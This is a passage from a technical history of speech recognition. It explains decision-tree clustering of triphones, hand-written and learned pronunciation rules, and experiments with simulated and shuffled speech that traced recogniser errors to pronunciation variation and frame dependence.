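To build the tree for one phone, the program collects every example of the phone in the training speech, along with its neighbours and its string of sound labels. It tries all 1,300 questions, each of which divides the examples into a yes group and a no group, and keeps the question whose groups are most uniform in sound. It keeps splitting the resulting groups in the same way, stopping when a group has too few examples or no question helps enough. Each final group, called a leaf, gets its own model. The tree also covers triphones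 that never occurred in training, because the program can still answer the questions about their neighbours and follow the answers to a leaf.

### One split with numbers

The program measures uniformity by likelihood, which is the probability that a model gives to the examples it was fitted to. The gain from a question is:

gain = log [ L(yes group) × L(no group) ÷ L(all examples) ]

where each L is the likelihood under the model that best fits that group. If the two groups sound different, two separate models will fit much better than one shared model, and the gain will be large.

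Picheny and colleagues work through a simpler problem, the pronunciation of the letter p. In four of their twelve examples, it sounds like p ("loophole", "peanuts", "pay" and one p of "apple"). In another four it is part of an f sound ("physics", "telephone", "graph", "photo"), and in the last four it is silent ("psycho", "pterodactyl", "pneumonia" and the other p of "apple"). One candidate question is whether the next letter is h.

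| Group | Sounds like p | Sounds like f | Silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All occurrences | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Next letter is h | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Next letter is not h | 3 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

Before the question, the best model gives each pronunciation a probability of one third. The base-2 log-likelihood is 12 × log₂(1/3), or −19.02. After the question, the yes group has probabilities of 1/5 and 4/5, and its log-likelihood is log₂(1/5) + 4 × log₂(4/5), or −3.61. The no group has probabilities of 3/7 and 4/7, which gives −6.90. The total is −10.51, so the gain is 8.51, which means the twelve pronunciations are about 365 times as probable as before.

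Two other questions in the lecture have gains of 3.02 and 0.51, so the program would choose the question about h. It would then look for the best question within each group. Maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising the remaining entropy, which here falls from 1.58 bits per p to 0.88.

For sounds, the calculation is longer but has the same form. A vowel before m or n usually becomes partly nasal, because the passage to the nose opens early. If a vowel's sound labels change a lot when a nasal follows it but little when a nasal precedes it, the question "is the next sound nasal?" will have a large gain, and the same question about the previous sound will have a small one. Bahl and colleagues simplified the likelihood by counting how often each label occurred in an example and ignoring the order of the labels. They considered this accurate enough for something as short as a phone.

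The program picks the best question at each step and never revises its choice. Computing the best possible tree is too hard, and Picheny and colleagues doubt that it would matter. A shortage of data is a more practical danger. They extend their tree for the letter p until it sorts all twelve examples perfectly, then use the test word "gopher" to show that it generalises badly.

### Reading a finished tree

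A finished tree is the most readable thing that training produces in these recognisers. One can write it out as an ordered set of rules. A small invented tree for /t/ might read:

1. If the previous phone is s, use variant 1 (as in "stop").
2. Otherwise, if the next phone is not a vowel, use variant 2 ("cats").
3. Otherwise, if the previous phone is a vowel, use variant 3 ("water").
4. Otherwise, use variant 4 ("tea").

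The order matters because the third rule applies only when the first two have failed. A phonologist will also notice that this tree sends "attack" to variant 3 along with "water", the same mistake as in the first version of the written tapping rule. Variant 3 would therefore blend taps and full stops, and the reader could predict that it will fit both kinds of word less well.

The obvious correction is to add a question about stress. People would have to add it themselves, because the tree can only use the questions they list, and IBM's questions concerned the identity of phones. If the phone list has a separate symbol for the weak vowel in "water", a question about that symbol could partly replace one about stress. It would not separate "photo", which has a tap, from "atone", which does not, because the same vowel follows the /t/ in both. The program would have to use an indirect clue, such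 as the vowel before the /t/. What the system can learn from the data therefore depends on how people chose to transcribe words.

A phonological rule has a condition and a result, but a tree shows only the condition. The result is a set of probabilities with a name like "variant 3", and nothing in the tree identifies it as a tap. At IBM each leaf contained a fenone model, so one system combined readable phones and questions with unreadable, nameless 10-millisecond units beneath them. To find out what a leaf sounds like, a person has to listen to the examples that were sorted into it.

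The trees had 45 leaves on average, so a typical tree contained 44 questions and all 55 trees contained around 2,400. A patient phonetician could read that many. Picheny and colleagues nevertheless list "can be hard to interpret" among the weaknesses of decision trees, because real problems can produce large ones. A reader could also make too much of a particular question. If two questions have nearly the same gain, a few extra recordings could change which one is chosen, and the reader would see a different rule in a system that behaved almost identically.

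Bahl and colleagues tested the trees on connected speech with a 5,000-word vocabulary. Ten people who had also supplied the training speech read 50 sentences. The word error rate was 10.3% with one model per phone and 5.9% with the trees. Five new speakers had comparable error rates. Considering more neighbouring phones helped, but increasing the number of leaves beyond 45 did not. The group also tried about 10,000 unshared triphone models, which did significantly worse than the trees. However, these triphones lacked several refinements that other laboratories were using.

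Other laboratories found the same pattern. Julian Odell's 1995 Cambridge University thesis, whose figures Picheny and colleagues reproduce, reports word error rates on four sets of test sentences with a 1,000-word vocabulary. The rates ranged from 5.7% to 9.7% with one model per phone, from 3.7% to 7.0% with triphones, and from 3.1% to 6.3% with decision trees.

IBM's explanation of why trees help is close to Kurzweil's claim about experts. Bahl and colleagues argued that phoneticians' rules depend on "human perception rather than acoustic reality", so they describe gross changes and ignore subtle ones that listeners don't need but a computer might use. This is plausible, and the fall in errors shows that the trees captured something useful about context. But the experiment compared the trees with phone models that didn't use context, not with hand-written rules, and the paper gives no example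 of a subtle regularity that phoneticians had missed. The improvement could have come largely from effects that phonetics textbooks already describe.

### Letting a program write the questions

The 130 sets of phones were the linguists' main contribution to the trees, and researchers later tested whether a program could supply them instead. Singh, Raj and Stern (1999), in *Automatic clustering and generation of contextual questions for tied states in hidden Markov models*, grouped phones by how similar their trained models were. They report that the resulting questions can replace the manual ones and improve accuracy. They also recommend the method for languages whose phonetics the designer doesn't know well, and for recognisers whose units are not phones.

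Chelba and Morton (2002), in *Mutual Information Phone Clustering for Decision Tree Induction*, grouped phones by which phones occur next to them, ignoring how they sound. Their program at Microsoft starts with each phone in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger loses the least information about which group follows which, until one group is left. Each group formed along the way becomes a question for the decision tree. Phones with similar neighbours end up together, and Stamp's model found the vowels on a similar principle.

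They built two recognisers each for German and Spanish, one with each kind of question list, and gave both versions nearly the same number of leaves. The test speakers were not in the training data.

| Test | Utterances | Word error rate, linguists' questions | Word error rate, automatic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| German dates | 192 | 15.1% | 17.7% |
| German numbers | 42 | 9.0% | 6.2% |
| German letters | 1,575 | 37.7% | 36.4% |
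| German digits | 363 | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| Spanish dates, first collection | 815 | 6.4% | 6.3% |
| Spanish dates, second collection | 2,857 | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Spanish spelling, first collection | 750 | 54.5% | 55.2% |
| Spanish spelling, second collection | 1,731 | 38.3% | 37.7% |

The automatic questions did better in five of the eight tests. Most of the differences are small, and the largest one in their favour comes from only 42 utterances. Chelba and Morton describe the automatic questions' result on German dates as significantly worse. Overall, the two lists seem about equally good, which is still striking for a program given no phonetic knowledge. The program also needed fewer questions, 61 against 106 for Spanish.

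Many of the automatic groups make phonetic sense. One contains two German diphthongs, and another contains mostly long vowels. But a third puts the "ch" of "Bach" together with the vowel at the end of "besser", and Chelba and Morton admit that no phonetician would have written it. A person can still read a tree that tests whether a sound is in this group, and can predict exactly where it will send each word. But they can't say what the two sounds have in common, so they would find it hard to judge whether the group reflects German pronunciation or an accident of the word list.

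These experiments show that linguists' classes of phones were dispensable, but not that the phones themselves were. The program in Chelba and Morton's study began with 51 German phones, 28 Spanish ones and a dictionary that gave the pronunciation of every word. It learned its groups from the strings of phones in that dictionary, so without the phones and the dictionary it would have had nothing to group.

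### Doing without the dictionary

Engineers had always been able to leave out the dictionary when the vocabulary was small. To recognise spoken digits, they could train one model for each word without using phones. Picheny and colleagues explain that this doesn't work for large vocabularies, because there are too few recordings of each word and none of new words. But they added in 2016 that the growing supply of recorded speech might cast doubt on this view.

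Neural networks made it practical to use spelling instead of phones. In 2018 Tara Sainath and colleagues at Google trained networks to turn English speech either into phonemes, which a dictionary then converted into words, or directly into letters. The letters gave better results on voice searches, and also when a single system had to recognise several dialects of English. A phonetic dictionary has to list how people pronounce each word, which is awkward when a Scot and a Texan pronounce it differently, whereas the spelling is the same for both.

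Most current recognisers are neural networks that output letters or short pieces of written words, and their builders no longer use phone lists, hand-written dictionaries or decision trees. These networks are much closer to what Kurzweil described than IBM's phone-based systems were. Yet even they get some phonology from people, because an alphabet is a rough analysis of speech into phonemes. A network can learn from the spellings "pat" and "bat" that the two words differ at the beginning and are otherwise alike. English spelling is unreliable, as "though" and "tough" show, so the network has to use the recordings to learn where the letters mislead.

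## Pronunciation rules: written by hand, learned as rules, or absorbed into the sound models

A pronouncing dictionary usually lists the careful form of each word, but people in conversation often depart from it. The final d of "did" can merge with the y of "you" to give "didja", the t of "west" can disappear, and "variety" can shrink from four syllables to two. A recogniser has to allow for such changes somewhere. An engineer can write a rule for them, as people did for Harpy's word boundaries. A program can learn alternative pronunciations from transcribed speech and store them as phones that a person can read. Or the dictionary can keep d and y, and the triphone for d before y can learn to accept a sound like j.

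### Nearly 200 rules at MIT

*Pronunciation Modeling Using a Finite-State Transducer Representation* (Hazen, Hetherington and colleagues, 2002) describes the rules in SUMMIT, a recogniser developed at MIT. The MIT group wrote nearly 200 rules, using its knowledge of phonetics and displays of recorded speech. One rule covers a /t/ at the end of a syllable after f or s, as in "west" and "crafts". It allows a full t, a t that stops the breath without an audible release, or no t. Another rule allows /s/ to become "sh" before /y/, so "this year" can sound like "thish year".

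SUMMIT keeps its rules, its dictionary and a list of 120 contractions such as "gonna" in separate layers. Software combines these with the grammar into a single network, in which "west" has a path for each permitted pronunciation. Training on recorded speech can give each path a probability, using expected counts much as Baum–Welch training does. Normally the probability is attached to the rule, so recordings of "west" also affect other words the rule applies to, such as "crafts". Letting the probabilities depend on the word as well made the network much larger but did not improve recognition.

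The group tested three sets of rules on calls to Jupiter, a telephone weather service with a vocabulary of 1,915 words. The basic set gave each phoneme one standard pronunciation. The next added rules for inserting and deleting sounds. It also included tapping, which changes the number of segments because SUMMIT treats an ordinary t as two, a closure and a release, and a tap as one. The full set added rules that change a sound's quality but not the number of segments, such as s becoming "sh".

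| Rules | Word error rate, all 1,888 utterances | Word error rate, 1,293 clean utterances | Connections in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 19.2% | 11.9% | 213,550 |
| With insertions and deletions | 18.4% | 10.9% | 279,340 |
| Full | 19.0% | 11.6% | 386,500 |

The rules for inserted and deleted sounds helped, but adding the rest undid most of the gain. Training the rule probabilities reduced the full set's error rate to 18.6%, which was still no better than the smaller set without training. Hazen and colleagues conclude that the acoustic models already handled changes in a sound's quality, so the extra rules only made the search more complicated. The differences are small, and SUMMIT may need deletion rules more than other recognisers. It divides a recording into segments before matching sounds, so a sound the speaker left out may still have to be matched to a whole segment, whereas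 a hidden Markov model can assign it as little as 10 milliseconds.

The full set of rules got more words wrong overall, but it described the speech better. In one recording of "Atlanta", the speaker replaced the first t with a catch in the throat and dropped the second. With the basic rules, SUMMIT labelled both as fully released t's, yet still recognised the sentence. With the full rules, it detected the catch in the throat.

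The phone labels also help the engineer find errors, because they show which variant the recogniser chose. The engineer can then look up the rule that allows that variant. Changing the rule for final t affects "west", "crafts" and every other word with the same pattern, while an exception for a single word can go in the dictionary. Either change can create or remove confusions with other words. For example, "guest" without its t sounds the same as "guess".

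Written rules can also use information that a triphone lacks. The phrases "the speech" and "this peach" can contain the same sequence of phones, but the p of "peach" has a puff of breath and the p of "speech" does not, because only in "speech" is the s in the same syllable as the p. In both phrases the p comes between s and "ee", so a standard triphone has to accept either kind of p. SUMMIT's dictionary marks syllable positions, which a rule can use to distinguish the two.

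### A rule file in current use

People can still write such rules for the Montreal Forced Aligner, a program that takes a recording and its transcript and finds when each word and phone occurs. According to Linguistics Methods Hub's *Montreal Forced Aligner*, its basic recipe trains hidden Markov models, first for single phones and then for triphones. The Montreal Forced Aligner's *Phonological rules* page explains that users can list rules in a text file. Each rule gives a sound or sequence, its replacement and the context on either side. These three come from the page's English examples:

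| Sound | Replacement | Before it | After it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | nothing | n | anything | "hand" becomes "han" |
| s k | k s | anything | end of word | "ask" becomes "aks" |
| vowel of "caught" | vowel of "cot" | anything | any sound except r | "caught" becomes "cot" |

The last rule exempts vowels before r because otherwise "stork" would become "stark". The file needs four versions of the rule to cover long and short vowels and vowels at the end of a word.

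The program applies the rules throughout the dictionary, deliberately generating too many pronunciations, and then keeps only those that occur in the recordings. The downloadable English dictionary also includes a probability for each pronunciation, estimated during training, according to the Montreal Forced Aligner's *English MFA dictionary v2.2.1* page.

Pruning makes it safer to write a rule that is too broad. The second rule is meant for "ask", according to the comment beside it, but it covers every word that ends in sk, so it also turns "desk" into "deks". If nobody in the recordings says "deks", that form should drop out. However, the program decides which variant a speaker used by comparing the sound with its acoustic models, so a poor match could keep a form that nobody said. A user who found "deks" in the finished dictionary could delete that entry without affecting other words.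 Restricting the rule to the vowel of "ask" would also remove the unwanted forms of "risk" and "dusk".

### Measuring how often a rule applies

In *Learning Phonological Rule Probabilities from Speech Corpora with Exploratory Computational Phonology*, Tajchman, Jurafsky and Fosler (1995), a group in Berkeley, used a recogniser to find out how often speakers follow ten optional pronunciation rules. They applied the rules to a dictionary of 160,000 words, which increased the number of pronunciations from 300,000 to 510,000, and a program tagged each pronunciation with the rules that produced it. The recogniser then chose the best-fitting pronunciation for every word in 7,203 sentences read aloud from the *Wall Street Journal*. They calculated each rule's probability by dividing the number of times it applied by the number of times it could have applied.

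The rule that turns t or d into a tap between a vowel and a weak vowel, as in "butter", applied 87% of the time. Unstressed vowels such as "ah" and "eh" weakened to the first vowel of "about" 60% of the time. A weak vowel and a following n merged into a single n-like syllable 35% of the time.

The probabilities partly reflect how the dictionaries represent words. The group had combined several dictionaries, and five sources could lead to the same pronunciation of "Adams", with a tap and a weak second vowel. All five needed the tap rule, but only one needed the rule that weakens the vowel, because the other four already listed a weak one. The program initially divided the credit equally among the five, so each such "Adams" counted as a full use of the tap rule but only a fifth of a use of the weakening rule.

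A reader can also see what the tap rule misses, because the rule is written out. It applies only before a weak vowel, so it correctly excludes "attack", but it also excludes "city" unless another rule has already weakened the final vowel. In a sample sentence from Tajchman and colleagues, the program labelled a tap in "freshwater" but a full t in "city's". The speaker may have said a full t, but the program could not have chosen a tap followed by an ordinary "ee".

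For most of the rules, the probabilities were close to those in TIMIT, where people had labelled the phones. Men tapped about 5% more often than women, and Tajchman and colleagues suggest that this is because men also spoke about 4% faster. *Building multiple pronunciation models for novel words using exploratory computational phonology* (Tajchman, Foster and Jurafsky, 1995) showed how to use a rule's probability for words that never occurred in the recordings. Correcting a rule's probability also changes the predictions for every word to which the rule applies.

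### Rules that a program finds

People wrote the ten rules, but decision trees can learn the conditions from data. Riley's *Some Applications of Tree-based Modelling to Speech and Language* (1989) used TIMIT to train trees that predict how a speaker will pronounce each phoneme. Like IBM's trees, they branch on neighbouring sounds, but each leaf gives the probabilities of named phones. In the tree for /t/, one leaf covers a /t/ between two vowels, the second unstressed. Speakers used a tap in 389 of its 899 examples (43%), more often than any other pronunciation. Riley and Ljolje's *Lexical Access with a Statistically-Derived Phonetic Network* (1991) puts the proportion at about 75% in contexts similar to "butter". Tajchman and colleagues found 87%, which suggests that the figure depends heavily on which contexts are included.

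Riley's trees for all the phonemes predicted 84% of TIMIT's labels exactly. For the question "Would your name be Tom?", they gave these probabilities for the sounds where the first two words meet:

| Phoneme | Most likely | Next most likely |
|---|---|---|
| d of "would" | j, 59% | d, 28% |
| y of "your" | y, 76% | no sound, 23% |

The program found the "didja" pattern without a hand-written rule. But choosing the most likely sound for each phoneme separately gives a j followed by a y, although speakers who say j usually drop the y. Riley therefore added the immediately preceding phone to the tree's inputs, so that it can learn how the two changes are connected.

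These trees are close enough to written rules that software can convert them into rules. In *Compilation of Weighted Finite-State Transducers from Decision Trees* (1996), Sproat and Riley turned 40 trees with 291 leaves into a system of weighted rules, one per leaf. One rule covers the vowel of "odd" at the start of a word, before a consonant made just behind the teeth. It gives a probability of 29% to that vowel, 39% to the vowel of "awed", and the rest to four other variants. On 300 test sentences, the converted rules gave the same pronunciations and weights as the trees.

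A person can therefore find the rule behind a wrong pronunciation and change its weights, but the change affects every word that reaches the same leaf. Lowering the probability that "odd" is pronounced "awed" also changes the probabilities for "honest" and probably "on". Retraining the tree would replace the edited weights.

A learned rule may also describe the recogniser rather than the language. Riley and Ljolje trained their tree on the output of a phone recogniser so that it would learn and allow for the recogniser's typical mistakes. If the tree gives "t" as a variant of /d/, a reader can't tell whether speakers say t or the recogniser mistakes d for t. The method had a word error rate of 16.8% on a standard set of spoken database queries. Riley and Ljolje called this a considerable improvement on the method's predecessor, but attributed it partly to better phone recognition, so the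 result doesn't show how much the tree contributed.

### Merging many pronunciations into one network

Another approach is to learn a separate network for each word. Stolcke and Omohundro (1994), in *Best-first Model Merging for Hidden Markov Model Induction*, start with a hidden Markov model in which every recorded pronunciation has its own path. A program then repeatedly merges the two states that give the best balance between fitting the recordings and keeping the model small, until merging no longer improves that balance.

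In an invented example, one speaker pronounces "often" as "off-en" and another as "ahf-ten". The initial model has two paths, each with a probability of 0.5. Merging the matching states after the first vowel leaves a choice of two vowels, then f, an optional t, and the ending. The merged model allows four pronunciations, including the unrecorded "off-ten" and "ahf-en", each with a probability of 0.25. The probability of the two recordings together falls from 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) to 0.0625 (0.25 × 0.25), but the model shrinks from nine states to six.

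Stolcke and Omohundro's real network for "often", built from 37 recordings in TIMIT, has the same general shape. Alternative first vowels lead to a shared f, followed by several endings, some with an optional t. Each state stands for one phone, so a reader can follow the paths and list the pronunciations.

They compared methods on 206 words, measuring how many phones, on average, each model treated as possible at each point. Lower is better.

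| Method | Effective choices per phone | States |
|---|---|---|
| List of recorded pronunciations | 1.979 | 4,084 |
| Baum–Welch, best version | 1.870 | 1,578 |
| Merging, one phone per state | 1.874 | 1,592 |
| Merging, several phones per state allowed | 1.849 | 1,204 |

Requiring one phone per state makes the network easier to read, and here it reduced accuracy only slightly. In a recogniser for restaurant enquiries, the word error rate was 40.6% with a single pronunciation per word from a commercial speech synthesiser, and 32.1% with merged networks. The gain might have come from having several pronunciations rather than from merging, and Stolcke and Omohundro say that further experiments would be needed to find out.

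If merging has created a pronunciation that nobody uses, a reader can see it in the network. The program cannot undo a merge, so someone would have to split the state by hand or rebuild the network. The correction is safe because it affects only one word, but removing a bad variant of "often" does not fix the same mistake in "soften".

### What triphones absorb

All these methods add pronunciations, but triphones might learn many of the changes without them. *What Kind of Pronunciation Variation Is Hard for Triphones to Model?* (Jurafsky, Ward and colleagues, 2001) tested this on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations. In an earlier simulation by Don McAllaster and colleagues (1998), the word error rate fell from 40% to 8% when the dictionary matched the actual pronunciations. Yet adding many pronunciations to a real recogniser's dictionary often increased its errors.

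The experiment used 2,780 utterances for which people had transcribed both the words and the phones. The recogniser was given the words and only had to match their phones to the sound. It did this once with the ordinary dictionary and once with a special dictionary containing the pronunciations each speaker had used. In "That is right", one speaker had pronounced "is" as "s" and dropped the final t's, so the special dictionary listed "right" with the pronunciation of "rye".

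Jurafsky and colleagues compared scores for the speaker's actual pronunciation and the ordinary dictionary pronunciation, before and after training the triphones on 69,607 Switchboard utterances. Training always used the ordinary dictionary. In 807 test utterances, the actual pronunciation scored higher before training but the dictionary pronunciation scored higher afterward, so the triphones had apparently learned to accept the speaker's departures from the dictionary. In another 1,047, the actual pronunciation scored higher both times, so the triphones still had some difficulty with those departures. In 750, the dictionary pronunciation scored higher both times.

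| | Ordinary dictionary better throughout | Ordinary dictionary better only after training | Actual pronunciation better throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utterances | 750 | 807 | 1,047 |
| Phones that differed from the dictionary | 27% | 29% | 34% |
| Syllables lost | 2.6% | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| Vowels weakened | 6.3% | 10.0% | 9.4% |
| Other phones replaced | 7.7% | 7.2% | 7.0% |
| Average training examples per triphone | 179 | 142 | 128 |

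Weakened vowels were about equally common in the second and third groups, so they did not prevent the ordinary dictionary from catching up. They were rarer in the first group, which suggests that they caused difficulty before training and much less afterwards. Replaced phones were about equally common in all three groups, so the triphones seem to handle them too, possibly even before the Switchboard training.

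Lost syllables were nearly twice as common in the third group as in the second. This makes sense because a triphone can accept a wider range of sounds, but it can't drop a sound from the word. If a speaker reduces "variety" to something like "vry-dy", the ordinary dictionary still requires the recogniser to match the missing vowels to some part of the recording.

This evidence is indirect. The recogniser was an early prototype with a word error rate of 64.7%, and the study compared matching scores rather than word errors. Lost syllables may not be the only reason for the third group's difference, because its utterances also had fewer training examples per triphone and a larger total share of phones that differed from the dictionary. The first group's 2.6% is also hard to explain, because those utterances lost more syllables than the second group but still fitted the ordinary dictionary from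 the start. However, results from SUMMIT, a very different recogniser, support the same conclusion and were measured in word errors. Rules for lost and added sounds helped, while rules for changes of quality did not.

This only partly supports the claim that experts need not know the rules. A phonologist's rule for s becoming "sh" adds little to a recogniser that can learn the change from recordings, but a rule or dictionary entry for a lost syllable still helps, because triphones cannot represent the loss.

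### Why more accurate phones can produce more word errors

In *Pronunciation Modeling by Sharing Gaussian Densities Across Phonetic Models*, Saraclar, Nock and Khudanpur (1999) expected better phonetic transcriptions to produce a better recogniser. They used three and a half hours of hand-labelled Switchboard speech to help transcribe the rest of the training data more accurately, then trained new acoustic models on the result. On 451 test utterances with hand-labelled phones, the share of wrong phones fell from 47.7% to 43.2%. But the word error rate rose from 48.7% to 50.1%.

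They attribute this to confusion between words. Their pronunciation model was a decision tree that allowed each word many variants, which often overlapped with the variants of other words. If "right" can lose its t, a recogniser that correctly identifies the sounds in "rye" still has to determine which word the speaker meant. A more accurate list of phones doesn't help with that decision, and adding variants makes it harder.

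Their alternative keeps one dictionary pronunciation for each word but widens the sound models. Suppose transcriptions show that speakers realise a certain /d/ as d 60% of the time and as j 40% of the time. The new distribution for each state of that /d/ is:

new distribution = 0.6 × distribution for d + 0.4 × distribution for j

The recogniser no longer has to choose between d and j, and a sound between them can get a reasonable score from both parts. Such sounds are common enough that Kam, Lee and Soong (2003) distinguish complete changes of phone from "sound changes", which neither phone's model fits well.

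On two hours of Switchboard conversations, the word error rate was 39.4% with the ordinary dictionary and 38.9% with the tree's explicit variants. Sharing distributions from the existing models gave 38.8%, about the same as the tree. Adding distributions from the more accurately transcribed speech reduced the rate to 38.2%, and retraining the combined model brought it to 37.7%. The combined model had nearly twice as many parameters as the original, but size does not explain the improvement, because a version with about as many parameters as the original reached 38.3%, and enlarging the original model in the usual way made it slightly worse.

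Before retraining, a person could read the 0.6 and 0.4 as how often people use each pronunciation of /d/. Retraining adjusts the weights and the distributions together to fit the recordings, so the weight on the former j part need no longer match the proportion of speakers who say j. Retraining made the numbers harder to interpret but brought the last half-point of improvement.

In a recogniser that has absorbed "didja", the dictionary still lists a plain d, so the change isn't visible there. An engineer who suspects that the d accepts too many j-like sounds has to align recordings with their transcripts and listen to what the model has matched to d. Reducing the weight of those sounds would affect "did you", "would you" and any other phrase that uses the same state, which may include contexts that a decision tree grouped together for other reasons. Further training could also restore the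 weight. To cover "variety" with syllables dropped, the engineer can add one line to the dictionary without changing the sound models, then test the recogniser again in case the shorter form matches something else that people say.

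## Failures whose causes had to be found by experiment

An engineer who already suspects one sound, such as the d of "did you", knows which recordings to listen to. But for many errors the designers had no suspected cause, even though they could look up any number in their model. One small research model from 2010 had 117,000 numbers (1,500 states with 78 each), and an engineer could not tell from any one of them which errors it contributed to.

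### Tracing a recording through the model

In 1988 George Doddington, Joseph Picone and John Godfrey, engineers at Texas Instruments, wrote that understanding how a model's structure affects its performance is "not a simple matter". They said this was why people seldom analysed errors in terms of the properties of the speech.

They traced the model's best path. The Viterbi algorithm finds this path in nearly the same way as the forward calculation, but keeps only the most probable way of reaching each state instead of adding up all of them. In the toy model, the best path for the string "tat" goes through states 2, 1 and 2, and accounts for 80% of the string's total probability. For speech, the best path assigns each short stretch of sound to a state.

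A path is only a list of state numbers, so the three engineers added a second set of numbers to the model, which the recogniser ignored. These described sounds in the form used for linear prediction, which let existing software turn a path into a picture of the spectrum or into audible speech. An engineer could then compare the model's version of an utterance with the original. If the model's version of "ships" buzzed where the speaker had hissed, for example, the engineer would know which states to examine. The three reported that such traces often led to improvements in a model's structure, but they gave no error rates.

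A trace can show a missing path or a state that covers the wrong sound. It helps much less when the fault lies in how the model scores every moment of every recording, because no single state stands out.

### Speech that a model generates

Researchers made artificial speech to look for faults of that kind. A hidden Markov model assigns probabilities to sounds, so a program can use it to draw sounds at random. The resulting speech fits all of the model's assumptions. If the recogniser gets many words wrong on this speech, the sounds it has to distinguish must overlap too much. If it gets nearly all of them right, its errors on real speech must come from differences between real speech and the model's assumptions. An experimenter can then restore the properties of real speech one at a time and see when the errors return.

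Don McAllaster and colleagues tried this in 1998 at Dragon Systems, the company James and Janet Baker had founded. *Studies in Acoustic Training and Language Modeling Using Simulated Speech Data* (McAllaster and Gillick, 1999) describes the method and reprints the main results. Their program looked up each word of a Switchboard telephone conversation in the dictionary, then converted the word's phones into triphones and the triphones into states. For each state it drew a duration at random, then drew that many frames. A frame is the set of measurements a recogniser takes from one brief slice of sound, typically every 10 milliseconds.

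In a second version, the program used the phones people had transcribed from the actual conversation. In 72 minutes of Switchboard, speakers said "that" 328 times and pronounced it in 117 ways, while Dragon's dictionary listed two.

The group had two acoustic models, each trained on a different set of about 30 hours of speech. They used the first to generate the artificial speech and tested both on recognising it.

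| Test speech | Word error rate, first model | Word error rate, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from dictionary pronunciations | 4.3% | 10.8% |
| Generated from transcribed pronunciations | 41.3% | 43.9% |
| Real | 48.2% | 48.8% |

The second model gives the fairer test, because testing the first on its own output is like testing it on its training data. Real pronunciations alone raised the second model's error rate from 10.8% to 43.9%, and the other differences between artificial and real speech added only another five percentage points. McAllaster and Gillick report that the group concluded that varied pronunciation, and the failure to model it properly, caused most of the errors.

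The researchers also checked whether the training procedure was causing the errors. They generated 32 hours of speech from one model and trained a new model on it from scratch. The new model's error rate was 45.8% on real speech, compared with 42.2% for the original, and 10.6% on artificial speech, compared with 9.0%. Training had recovered most of the structure in the data, so it was unlikely to be the main problem.

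The result on pronunciation may be exaggerated. The acoustic models were trained on recordings paired with dictionary pronunciations, and triphones absorb some of the variation in how people say a sound. Speech generated from the transcriptions may therefore contain some of that variation twice, first in the choice of phones and again in the sounds generated for each phone, which already mix different pronunciations.

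### Counting the same evidence many times

Larry Gillick later reached a different diagnosis with Steven Wegmann. *Why has (reasonably accurate) Automatic Speech Recognition been so hard to achieve?* (Wegmann and Gillick, 2010) examined the assumption that each frame depends only on its state. Engineers had always known that this assumption was false, but not how many errors it caused.

A hidden Markov model scores a recording by multiplying together the probabilities of its frames. This is correct only if, once the state is known, knowing one frame doesn't help predict the next. Two frames of the same vowel can be similar without breaking this rule, because the model already accounts for what is typical of that vowel. But they also share departures from the average, which does break the rule. If a speaker's vowel is slightly more nasal than usual in one frame, it will almost certainly be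 slightly more nasal in the next.

In the earlier example, "the writer published a novel", the language model favoured "writer" over "rider" by 6 to 1. Suppose that one frame of the vowel fits "rider" slightly better, by 1.25 to 1. If the vowel lasts for ten nearly identical frames, the other nine add almost no information. The evidence for "rider" is still about 1.25, so "writer" should win by about 6 to 1.25. But the recogniser treats the frames as ten separate pieces of evidence and multiplies ten factors of 1.25 together, which gives about 9.3. Because 9.3 is greater than 6, it prints "rider".

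Each number in this example is correct, so someone could check the probability of every frame and still not discover why the recogniser chose the wrong word.

### Shuffling real speech

Wegmann and Gillick used a deliberately simple recogniser, trained on 66 hours of sentences read aloud from the *Wall Street Journal*. Its word error rate was 18% on real test sentences and 0.2%, or 16 wrong words, on speech generated from the model. The second figure surprised them because it meant that the sounds of the model's 1,500 states hardly overlapped.

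The model assumed that frames were independent and that the measurements in each state followed a bell curve. Real speech violated both assumptions. If the measurements had followed the model's bell curves, the variance of a state's scores would have been 19.5, but the median variance across states was 54.9. Either false assumption might have caused the errors.

To separate them, Wegmann and Gillick collected all the real frames that the model had assigned to each state. They then rebuilt the test sentences by replacing every frame with one drawn at random from the same state's collection. The real frames still fitted the bell curves as badly as before, but neighbouring frames no longer came from the same moment of speech. The error rate was about 0.5%, so the bell curves caused few errors when the frames were independent.

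In a further experiment they shuffled only some of the frames. The speech stayed in each state for 3.4 frames on average, and they treated the first frame of each stretch separately from the rest.

| First frame of each stretch | Later frames | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Shuffled | 0.6% |
| Shuffled | Copies of the first | 4.4% |
| Real | Shuffled | 5.7% |
| Real | Real | 17.7% |
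| Real | Copies of the first | 23.8% |

Restoring only the first frame of each stretch raised the error rate from 0.6% to 5.7%, so the dependence must extend beyond a single state. The later frames of real speech contribute little because they are already much like the first. In the rows with copies, replacing these later frames with copies of the first increased errors by only about a third, while doing the same with shuffled frames multiplied errors by seven.

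Some of the dependence between frames comes from the measurements, because 26 of the 39 numbers in each frame describe how the sound is changing, which is calculated using neighbouring frames. Wegmann and Gillick repeated the test using only the other 13 numbers. The error rate was 30% on real speech and 1.4% on shuffled speech, so the main result did not depend on those 26 numbers.

Another objection is that shuffling mixes speakers. After a 2013 talk on this work, an audience member suggested that ten people each saying a word once might give more information than one person saying it ten times. Wegmann and Gillick had already tried drawing all the frames of a sentence from its own speaker, which gave an error rate of 2.0%. That is higher than 0.5%, possibly because they had too few frames from each speaker to remove all the dependence, but still far below 18%.

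The objection does limit what the experiment can show, because shuffled speech contains more independent evidence than real speech and so is easier to recognise. Even a model that handled dependence perfectly might get many more than 0.5% of real words wrong. The fall from 18% to 0.5% shows that dependence matters a great deal, but not how many errors a better model would avoid.

### Putting the dependence back

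Gillick, Gillick and Wegmann (2011), in *Don't multiply lightly*, turned the method into a sequence of tests. They first simulated every step by which the model produces speech, then replaced one simulated component at a time with a real one, for example by using the real durations of the states instead of durations drawn from the model. The change in word error rate at each step measures how much the corresponding assumption adds to the error rate.

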